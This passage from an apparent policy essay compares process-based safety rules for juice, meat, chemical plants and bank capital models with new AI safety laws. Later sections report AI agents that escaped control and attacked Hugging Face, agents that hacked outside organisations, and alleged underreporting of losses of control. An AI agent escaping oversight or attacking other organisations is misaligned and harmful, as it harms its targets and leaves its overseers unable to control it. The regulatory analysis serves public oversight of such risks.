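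Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used national outbreak records and a difference-in-differences design to estimate an effect of roughly 500 illnesses a year, which is substantial for one type of product. The records begin in 1998 and the largest producers had to comply from January 2002, so the study has only about four years of data from before compliance was required. A single large outbreak in those years could shift the result considerably.

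The juice result is also hard to attribute to planning alone. Every producer under the rule had to achieve the 5-log reduction as well as write a plan, and most of the benefit may have come from the required reduction. The meat figures have the same problem, because the USDA introduced legal limits on *Salmonella* alongside HACCP. The two food programmes are therefore better evidence for combining a process rule with a measured standard than for a process rule on its own.

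In 2015 the FDA extended hazard planning to many other food factories. The foods concerned cause about 903,000 illnesses a year at a cost of $2.2 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *Stopping Contaminated Food Hazards Before They Arise* (2015). The FDA calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented about 157,000 of these illnesses, or 17%, but it did not forecast how many the rule would prevent.

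### Rare accidents and an 80% forecast

OSHA was more confident about chemicals, predicting that its standard would cut the risk by 80% in years six to ten and prevent 264 deaths a year. Rosenthal and colleagues report no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries in the first five years of accident data collected by the EPA, from 1995 to 1999. According to European figures, the number of major accidents stayed roughly constant after similar rules came in.

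A longer study for the EPA, *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007), compared two sets of reports from 10,446 plants, filed in 1999–2000 and 2004–2005, each covering the previous five years of accidents. The accident rate fell significantly between the two periods, mainly because fewer accidents injured employees and contractors. Accidents with consequences outside the plant did not become less common, and accidents did not become measurably less severe. This is disappointing, because protecting the neighbours was the main thing the EPA's programme was supposed to add.

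All of these plants were under the rule, so the study compares before with after and has no unregulated group. It may also understate the benefit. The number of plants filing dropped from 15,145 to 12,065, partly because some had cut their stocks below the thresholds or switched to safer materials. A plant that got rid of its chlorine may be the programme's greatest success, but it would have left the sample. Kleindorfer and colleagues are cautious about reading the drop this way, because some plants that should have reported may not have done so.

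Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40% fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997 as a further sign of progress. But half of that period came before OSHA's standard, so the figure is weak evidence of the standard's effect.

Rosenthal and colleagues give two possible reasons why the expected decline did not occur. Good management may not prevent major accidents as well as regulators believe, or the rules may have failed to produce good management. They choose the second, and suspect that many plants, perhaps most, have no effective management system. Their emphasis on management is supported by an official European guidance document, according to which management failures contributed to more than 85% of reported accidents.

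That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators who search a plant after an explosion will usually find some management failure, and they would probably find failures at many plants that never exploded. As a better test, Rosenthal and colleagues propose comparing plants that had accidents with similar plants that did not, to see which features of management predict the difference. Without a comparison like this, investigators may judge a management system ineffective only because an accident happened.

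An inspector can learn little about how well a plant manages safety from a clean accident record. A plant with a 1% chance of a major accident each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If better management halves the yearly risk, that chance rises to about 95%. Since ten years without a major accident are likely in both cases, the inspector has to judge the management directly.

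### Checking the log without judging the plan

Inspectors have found that difficult. The USDA has staff in every meat and poultry plant it regulates, which is about as much access as a regulator can get. In 2000 and 2001 it reviewed 47 of these plants in depth and found significant HACCP violations in 44. In 42 of them, the hazard analysis was incomplete. The sample was less than 1% of the plants, so the rate elsewhere could be different, but the result suggests that many firms had done the hazard analysis, the first step of HACCP, badly.

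The regular inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan, but generally lacked the training in microbiology to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas.

For example, if the apple juice maker forgets patulin in step one, it sets no control point for patulin, and nobody has to monitor the sorting table. Its temperature log can be perfect for years, and an inspector who compares the log with the plan will find nothing wrong, because the plan omits patulin.

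Access is a bigger problem with seafood. The FDA could visit each fish processor only once a year and looked at a single product line each time. In about half the visits, that line was not running, so the inspector could only read documents. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it.

A firm also has reasons to omit known hazards from the plan. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to notice, especially if the remedy is expensive. Protecting whistleblowers helps, because an employee may know what the plan omits.

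*Salmonella* fell even though many hazard analyses were incomplete. The plants may have improved the steps they did cover, or the USDA's *Salmonella* tests may have pushed them to clean up regardless of what their plans said. Something unrelated to the rules may also have helped. The before-and-after figures cannot separate these explanations, but they show that results can improve under an inadequate plan, at least when somebody is also measuring them.

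### Auditors and the plants that pay them

A government short of inspectors can let private auditors do some of the inspections. Auditors may specialise in one kind of plant and learn to spot its typical faults. But Coglianese and Lazer expect auditors whom the plant chooses and pays to be at least slightly more lenient than officials.

In 2008 a private auditor rated Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Georgia "superior". The company had hired the auditor, which stood to lose a client if it gave a bad rating. Later that year, *Salmonella* in the company's products began an outbreak that made more than 700 people ill and that investigators linked to nine deaths. Nestlé, which stood to lose a great deal if it put contaminated peanuts in its products, had earlier sent its own staff to inspect the company's plants and had decided not to buy from it.

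Audits by a plant's own staff can fail in a similar way. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, describes a recent case (CSB 2026). Honeywell audited its plant in Geismar, Louisiana, every three years from 2014 to 2023. In October 2021 a release of hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas, killed a worker. In January 2023 a piece of heating equipment exploded and released more than 800 pounds (about 360 kg) of the same gas and 1,600 pounds of chlorine. A third release seriously injured a contract worker in June 2024. The CSB says internal audits often miss systematic deficiencies, although one plant's history cannot show how often.

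### When a plan changes what people do

A procedure can even make an accident worse, as happened at Kuraray's chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas. The plant had an emergency valve that could send flammable ethylene to a flare, where it would burn safely. To open it, an operator had to fill in a form, get a supervisor's approval and remove two physical barriers. During the incident, these steps kept the people who saw the danger from acting in time. The ethylene went into the open air and caught fire, injuring several workers.

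A useful plan therefore gives someone on site a clear condition for acting and the authority to act. The juice maker's operator has both, since they must stop the line when the temperature falls below 71°C and can do so without asking anyone. Knight Capital's engineers had no such guidance. An inspector can check for this with little effort by asking the operator on duty what would make them stop the process and whether they could do it alone.

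Second, the regulator should check what the firm did about the problems its plan identified. A hazard analysis that never leads to a purchase, a redesign or a refusal is probably a formality. Some responses are easier to verify than others. Coglianese and Lazer note that an occasional visit can confirm that a factory has installed refrigeration equipment, whereas checking daily habits such as cleaning surfaces may need an inspector on site almost all the time. Where a firm decides against a safety measure, the regulator can ask it to write down why. This doesn't force the firm to spend money, but it makes it harder for managers to say after an accident that they did not know about the hazard.

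None of these checks replaces an expert who can read the hazard analysis and notice what is missing. A regulator of AI agents would probably need to hire people who can attack a purchasing agent themselves. Someone who can only confirm that the furniture maker has a fraud-control plan would miss any type of fraud the plan leaves out, just as an inspector who only confirms that a juice maker has a hazard analysis would miss that it omits patulin.

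### The EPA's proposal to cut back its programme

The EPA strengthened several of these checks in 2024 and is now trying to remove many of them. Under the 2024 rule, a plant must hire an outside auditor after a single reportable accident. Certain workers can stop dangerous work, and plants must document why they declined some kinds of safety recommendations. Some refineries and chemical manufacturers must also assess whether safer technologies are practicable, and in some cases adopt them.

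EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, would withdraw or weaken all of these duties. The agency expects the change to save about $240 million a year. It was still a proposal in August, when the law firm Spencer Fane summarised its 14 issues in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

The EPA offers two options for outside audits. The first would abolish the requirement. The second would keep it only for plants with two reportable accidents in five years, and end it after ten years whatever the results. The CSB compared how these options and the 2024 rule would have applied at Geismar. Under the 2024 rule, the fatal release of 2021 would have required an outside auditor to lead the 2023 audit, probably before the third accident. The EPA's second option would not have required an outside audit until 2026,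 and the first would not have required one at all. The CSB says an earlier outside audit could have prevented the 2024 injury, but the evidence does not show that it would have.

The argument over stop-work authority is similar. The EPA thinks existing duties on operating procedures and maintenance already ensure that plants correct faults safely. The CSB replies by citing Kuraray, which is a fairly direct counterexample because the operating procedures there were part of the problem.

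The more general disagreement is about evidence. In *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the EPA says it wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the rule reduces accidents. The CSB objects that the EPA would remove the requirements before the industry has fully implemented them, so nobody could ever measure their effect. According to the EPA, most of the key provisions in its earlier 2017 amendments never took effect, and it rescinded or modified some of them in 2019.

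The EPA is partly responsible for the lack of data. Its *OSWER Risk Management Program Evaluation Scoping Project* (2013) asked whether inspections under the programme reduce accidents and concluded that the existing records could not support an evaluation. Even the assumption that plants become safer in response to an inspection was untested. At the time, the EPA told its regional offices to inspect at least 4% of plants a year. At that minimum rate, a plant would be inspected once every 25 years on average.

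So the absence of proof is only weak evidence about whether the 2024 duties work. The CSB's investigations can't settle the question either, because the CSB examines plants where something went wrong and cannot count the accidents that a rule prevented. The EPA could get better evidence by introducing outside audits at some plants a few years before others and comparing the two groups. The juice rule already took effect in stages, with large producers complying in 2002 and the smallest in 2004. Bennear could measure the effect of planning laws only because some states had them and others did not.

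## Bank capital rules that rely on banks' own risk models

From 2007, large German banks moved to a new capital rule one group of loans at a time, so for several years the old and new rules applied side by side, sometimes to loans to the same company. This made it possible to compare the two rules, and a similarly gradual introduction could show the EPA whether its own rules work. The new rule let a bank estimate the risk of its own loans, and the lower the estimate, the less capital it had to hold. A bank could therefore lower its capital requirement by reporting less risk, whereas a chemical plant can't escape its duties by reporting that chlorine has become less poisonous. An AI developer whose obligations depend on its own tests of its model could reduce them in much the same way as a bank.

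### Capital and risk weights

A bank's capital is the funding it does not have to repay, mainly its shareholders' money. Suppose a bank lends €100, of which €92 comes from depositors and €8 from shareholders. If it loses €5 on the loans, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay every depositor. If it loses €10, it is €2 short, and either the depositors or the state must cover the difference. The usual reason for requiring a minimum amount of capital, as Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) explain in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, is that deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout encourage banks to take more risk, with less capital, than is good for everyone else.

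The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees international minimum standards that each country then puts into law. Its first agreement, Basel I (1988), gave each type of asset a risk weight of between 0% and 100%. Multiplying every asset by its weight and adding up the results gives the bank's risk-weighted assets, and

capital required = 8% × risk-weighted assets.

A loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so a bank lending €1 million needed €80,000 of capital whether the borrower was thriving or close to bankruptcy. Weaker borrowers pay more interest, so the rule gave banks a reason to prefer them.

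Basel II, which took effect in 2007, was meant to correct this. A bank could stay with fixed risk weights (the standard approach) or apply to use its own models (the internal ratings-based approach). In the simpler version of the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts that into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates other quantities, such as how much it would lose after a default.

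The median borrower in the German data had an estimated default probability of 0.38%. The formula gives that borrower a risk weight of about 65%, so an unsecured loan of €1 million requires €51,900 of capital. If the true probability were 0.54%, the loan should require €60,900. An error of 0.16 percentage points, which is hard to spot for any single borrower, would let the bank hold €9,000 less capital.

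### What the supervisors checked

German supervisors set conditions on banks' use of their own risk models. A bank had to submit a plan for moving its loans to the model-based approach, portfolio by portfolio, normally within five years. Before each move, it had to show that it had used the model in its own business for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. Once the supervisor approved a model, every loan in the portfolio moved permanently, so the bank could not move only the loans for which the new approach was most favorable. The bank then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates did not match actual defaults. Loan officers could override an estimate they thought unreasonable, but frequent overrides could lead the supervisor to demand a new model.

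This process rule was demanding, probably more so than anything American food inspectors could apply to a hazard analysis. But it involved an enormous amount of work, because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

### The same borrower under two rules

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's credit register, which records loans of €1.5 million or more. Their sample includes 1,603 banks. The 45 that chose the model-based approach were mostly very large and made about half the loans.

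During the changeover, each of these banks had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its models and others still under fixed weights. It reported default probabilities for both groups, but a lower probability reduced the capital it had to hold only for the first group. The table gives averages for 2008 to 2012.

| | Capital set by the bank's model | Capital set by fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
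| Predicted defaults within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual defaults | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight under the model formula | 49% | 59% |
| Initial loan losses | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Estimated interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks predicted too few defaults on loans where the prediction affected their capital requirements, and slightly too many on loans where it did not. The financial crisis can't easily explain the difference, because both groups of loans went through it and the forecasts for the first group were too low in every year, including the recovery.

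Because the two groups might still have contained different kinds of borrower, Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year, one under each approach. In Germany, as in most countries, a default on one loan normally counts as a default on all of a company's loans, so every lender is estimating the same probability of default. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold.

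The pattern also follows the banks' incentives. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in a low estimate saves the most capital. Behn and colleagues divided the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported default probability:

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of those predicted | Capital per €100 lent, from reported risk | Capital per €100 lent, from actual defaults |
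|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold. About €24 billion of that came from the supposedly safest group. Banks with little capital to spare also reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalised banks did for the same company. The larger of the 45 banks underreported less than the smaller ones.

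The banks' own risk models were better at telling likely defaulters from sound borrowers than the models used for loans with fixed risk weights. But a model that ranks borrowers well can still underestimate every borrower's probability of default, and the capital requirement is then too low because it depends on that estimate.

### What the banks charged

A bank that underestimates a risk by mistake should also charge too little for it. The credit register does not contain interest rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayment patterns and companies' accounts. They found that banks charged higher rates on the loans their models rated as less risky, even among loans to the same company in the same year. This suggests that the banks knew the loans were riskier than they had told the supervisor.

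This is the most interesting evidence in the study but also the least direct. The rates are estimates and cover only 11,759 of nearly 300,000 observations, though the other results look similar within that subset.

The low estimates could also be unintentional. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will tend to win that company's business, so the loans it ends up with will have risk estimates that are too low. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out. But a bank that thought a borrower was unusually safe would presumably offer it a lower interest rate, and these banks charged higher rates.

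Another possibility is that supervisors made the models too rigid to keep up with events. If so, banks under the advanced version, which gives them more discretion, should have done better. Instead, their risk weights tended to be lower and their losses higher, though the sample was too small for a full statistical test.

Behn and colleagues, who do not accuse the banks of fraud, found that forecasts were too low mainly for new loans. The shortfall was about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009, and 1 point larger in 2010, for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Estimates for existing borrowers did not suddenly fall when a portfolio moved to the new approach; a supervisor would have noticed if they had. Some inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, are matters of judgement, and a loan officer can leave out bad news without changing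 the approved model.

Supervisors had little chance of detecting this underestimate from one portfolio. In the safest group, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. A portfolio of 200 such loans, if they default independently, has about a 35% chance of no defaults in a given year, even though the risk is nine times what the bank reported. The researchers could pool all the banks' loans, whereas supervisors assessed models one at a time and did not see interest rates.

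The reform also shifted lending toward the 45 banks, whose loans grew by about 9% relative to those of the other banks. The largest increases went to borrowers with low estimated risk. Cheaper credit may have helped those borrowers, but the study does not weigh that benefit against the banks' lower capital.

### JPMorgan's new model

A bank can also lower its reported risk by replacing its risk model. In January 2012, a London trading unit of JPMorgan was breaching its limit on value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about 5 trading days in 100. According to a later US Senate subcommittee investigation, the unit switched to a new model at the end of the month and its reported value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The breach ended and the traders enlarged their positions, which eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

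JPMorgan's internal reviewers had approved the model even though it relied on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated market volatility. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised its published risk figure for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

So part of the reduction was a plain mistake, and the traders might have lost heavily under the old model too. But a reviewer should have been suspicious of a change that halved the measured risk of a portfolio just when its owners needed a lower number. An error in the other direction would probably have been found much sooner, because the traders would have complained.

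### Two backstops

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee let banks keep using their own risk models but added two simple rules to limit the damage when the models are wrong.

The leverage ratio requires a bank's highest-quality capital to equal at least 3% of its total exposures, which are roughly its assets plus certain off-balance-sheet commitments. The calculation does not weight exposures by risk, so a bank cannot reduce the requirement by changing a risk model.

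The output floor, agreed in 2017, limits how much a bank can save by using models. Its risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. Suppose a bank's models produce risk-weighted assets of 40 and the standard approach produces 100:

- without the floor, capital is 8% × 40 = 3.2
- the floor is 72.5% × 100 = 72.5
- with the floor, capital is 8% × 72.5 = 5.8

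If the same bank has total exposures of 150, the leverage ratio requires 4.5. That is more than the models alone would demand but less than the floor does, so the floor decides. (This leaves out extra buffers and differences in which kinds of capital count.)

The floor limits the reward for optimistic risk estimates but does not remove it. A bank still gains by lowering its models' result from 100 to 72.5, and gains nothing by lowering it further.

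For the safest group of German loans, a 72.5% floor would have raised capital from €1.90 to €5.80 per €100, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. But the floor applies to a bank's total, so high requirements on risky loans can offset low ones on loans that only look safe. The 2017 agreement also set a minimum default probability of 0.05% for company loans, which would have had little effect here because the average estimate in the safest group was already 0.06%.

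### Do floors make banks measure risk less carefully?

Critics of the floor argue that it brings back the fault in Basel I. When the floor sets a bank's capital requirement, an extra €100 loan with a standard weight of 100% requires €5.80 of capital, whether the bank's model rates the borrower as very safe or fairly risky. The bank then has a reason to lend to the riskier borrower, who pays more interest, and less reason to spend money on a good model. The leverage ratio is cruder still, because it requires the same capital for a government bond as for an equally large loan to a struggling airline.

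The objection is right about the choice between borrowers, which is a real drawback. It is less convincing about measurement, because a bank needs good estimates to set its interest rates whatever the regulator does. In Germany, the interest rates banks charged reflected default risk better than the probabilities they reported to supervisors. The banks seem to have measured risk well enough for their own purposes, and the link to capital requirements distorted what they reported.

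Behn and colleagues also doubt that models built by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would still adapt their behaviour to whatever the models measured. They see their results as support for simpler rules with less discretion.

A backstop that sets the requirement for most banks most of the time has become the main rule, with all the faults of a crude one. American regulators gave this reason when they relaxed an additional leverage requirement for the largest banks in November 2025, saying it had discouraged low-risk business such as trading government bonds.

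### The rules at the end of 2026

The EU has applied the output floor since January 2025 and is raising it in steps. The UK plans to start in January 2027. In the US, the largest banks already calculate their capital under both a standardised and a model-based approach, and the more demanding result applies, as the law firm Moore & Van Allen explains. That amounts to a floor of 100%. For the bank in the example, the rules work out as follows:

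| Rule | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| EU in 2026: 55% floor | 55 | 4.4 |
| UK from January 2027: 60% floor | 60 | 4.8 |
| EU and UK from 2030: 72.5% floor | 72.5 | 5.8 |
| US, largest banks: the higher of two calculations | 100 | 8.0 |

The comparison is rough because the standard methods differ between countries and the EU has temporary concessions, such as those for some loans to companies without a credit rating.

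A US proposal of March 2026 would go further, replacing the double calculation with a single standardised method and, according to the legal news site Mondaq, ending the use of internal models for credit and operational risk. Banks could still use models for trading risk, but only if supervisors approve and the models prove robust for each trading desk, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). Mondaq notes that the proposal departs from the international standard by omitting the output floor for trading risk. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

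Regulators can drop banks' own models without requiring more capital, because how much capital a bank must hold and who measures its risk are separate decisions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies behind the proposal, expects this and two related proposals to modestly reduce the total capital in the banking system but leave it well above its level before the financial crisis (OCC 2026).

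### Guidance on models, and the gap for AI agents

Banks also use models for purposes unrelated to capital, such as approving credit cards or detecting money laundering. From April 2011, the main American guidance on managing them was a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning that competent people with enough independence and influence should question a model's assumptions and limits. It also called for banks to compare forecasts with results. JPMorgan began using its spreadsheet model nine months later, so the guidance alone did not ensure a serious review.

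On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, banks should fit their controls to their size, complexity and use of models. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to the consultancy KPMG, supervisors can still act when poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

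Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers other AI models. The guidance therefore applies when a bank scores loan applications with a conventional statistical model, but not when it gives the same applications to an agent that reads the accounts, searches the news and decides. The bank's general duty to operate safely still applies to its use of the agent, but banks have less specific guidance for the more autonomous system. In April the agencies were planning to ask for information on AI models, including agents, and KPMG expected further measures to be considered.

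Under the German procedure, a bank that wanted to use an agent's ratings to determine its capital requirement would need three years of experience with the model before approval. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the agent's underlying model several times.

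## Safety management duties for AI companies

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act require certain AI companies to work out how their systems could cause serious harm, decide what to do about it, and show others part of that work. These are process rules, like the ones for juice makers and chemical plants. Cary Coglianese, who helped define this kind of rule, and the computer scientist Colton Crum have argued for applying it to AI.

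### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, compare fixed technical rules to the barriers beside a road, which help only if the builder knows where the road goes. They would rather make companies keep AI on a leash, which leaves it room to move but needs a person at the other end. Without the metaphor, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems differ greatly from one another and change quickly.
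2. Fixed technical rules and uniform tests therefore fit them badly.
3. Companies know more about their own systems than regulators do.
4. A duty to plan, with outside oversight, can make companies use that knowledge to protect the public.

They conclude that a company whose AI could do significant harm should have to document what the system is for, identify how it could fail, test it, act on the results and keep doing so, while regulators or auditors check the work.

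AI varies widely in its uses and risks. A single general-purpose model can write software, give medical information or buy boxes, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than 1,000 AI risks. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively place nearly 40% of 106 AI uses in the AI Act's risk categories. But the companies that build the underlying models vary much less. A regulator could get to know a few dozen developers individually, but not every firm that uses a purchasing agent. The premise is therefore stronger for deployers than for developers.

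The second premise needs more exceptions. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race in a model, which fails if the model infers race from postcodes and can also stop developers from checking for discrimination. But they accept that an AI braking system should pass the same test as any other brakes, and that a law could require chatbots to give a crisis line number to users who ask about self-harm. The furniture maker's €2,000 payment cap is another such rule, because it addresses a specific harm from a general technology. The premise therefore holds for AI as a whole but not for quite a few particular harms, and Coglianese and Crum would allow narrow rules for those alongside the duty to plan.

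It is harder to say how much companies know. A juice maker can follow an apple from the truck to the bottle. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI by its own account learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI still knew far more about its agents than any government did. But a process rule needs the company to know enough to control the risk, and knowing more than the regulator may fall well short of that. (Some of the relevant knowledge also sits with other companies in the supply chain.)

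Coglianese and Crum rely on the studies of toxic chemical planning and juice safety described earlier for the last premise. The results are encouraging, but the juice producers also had to meet a measured standard, and the German banks show that companies may understate risk when they gain from doing so. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may just "go through the motions", so they want audits.

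An example from Coglianese and Crum shows how much depends on the person supervising an AI system. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her, and the human monitor was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. That seems plausible, though the company already had a person in the car whose job was to take over.

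### What companies must write, do and report

| Law | Applies from | What the company writes | What it reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management and technical documents | Serious incidents | Only for some systems |
| AI Act and Code of Practice, largest models | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each model | Both documents, and serious incidents | Independent evaluators, under the Code |
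| SB 53 | January 2026 | A public safety framework and a report on each new model | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Not required, but the company must disclose its use of outside evaluators |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | A public safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Much as in California |

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk through a "continuous iterative process". They must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, evaluate them, adopt measures against them, and watch for new ones once the system is on sale. In most cases the provider then assesses its own compliance and registers the system in an EU database. It must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if a risk appears.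 Gardhouse and colleagues point out, however, that the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to implement the oversight measures the provider has to specify.

The EU AI Act's rules for the largest models, which mostly qualify through their training compute, are already in force. A developer can comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which spells out the Act's general duties. Under the Code, the developer writes a framework for managing serious risks and sends it to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It tests each model in realistic conditions, including with the tools an agent would have, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk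 is too high, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It should send the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 developers have signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused. Developers that don't sign must satisfy the Act another way. Under the Code, each company chooses the safeguards it considers "appropriate" and explains why. For example, the Code lists a model's ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk but does not prescribe an emergency stop for agents.

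SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe (which the law defines by the scale of the harm), what safeguards it would apply, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This matters for agents because developers often run their most capable ones internally first. The company must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of internal use, and it must tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million. New York's law is similar but sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines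 of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Under both state laws, the company largely writes the standard it must meet. The states can punish a false statement or a broken commitment, but a company that commits to very little gives them little to enforce. Publication is supposed to counter this by letting investors, customers and journalists compare companies' frameworks.

### Frameworks, incidents and a lawsuit

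In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or had a systematic way of looking for unforeseen risks. The criteria were SaferAI's own, and a company's practice can be better than its written framework suggests. Most of these frameworks were also written before companies were required to have one, so newer versions may be better.

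First attempts at compulsory plans also tend to be poor, as the early seafood plans were. Reed and colleagues cite a review by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, of the first risk assessments that a 2023 law required online platforms to write. Many of the assessments left out important information about governance and did not clearly identify who was responsible for them.

The most serious allegations so far are in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. In the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering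 subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

No court has ruled on any of this. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also says that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. A company can leave an incident out of its public reports without breaking a reporting duty if the incident doesn't meet the legal definition that triggers the duty.

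California is relying on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. That is trivial for OpenAI, but a court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, and a court order requiring this would probably matter more than the penalties.

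The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August and notes that developers of the largest models had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, instead dates the requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients.

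The Commission's tone has since sharpened. On 11 September a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

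It is disputed whether the Act applies to those incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act is mainly about models that companies place on the EU market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. SB 53's duty to manage the risks of internal use seems better suited to this situation.

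The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit. METR, the private group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, employs about 30 people to study a much narrower set of risks. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute, and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. Like the American meat inspectors, the AI Office could easily end up checking documents without enough staff who can find what is missing from them.

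### How autonomy weakens each stage of governance

More staff would not answer the objection that Reed and colleagues raise. They find that the laws they studied all expect companies to manage technology in four stages: identify the risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failures, and correct what went wrong. An autonomous agent makes each of these harder:

- Identify: the company has to foresee what the agent might do, but the agent chooses its own steps, and the risks change with the task and the tools.
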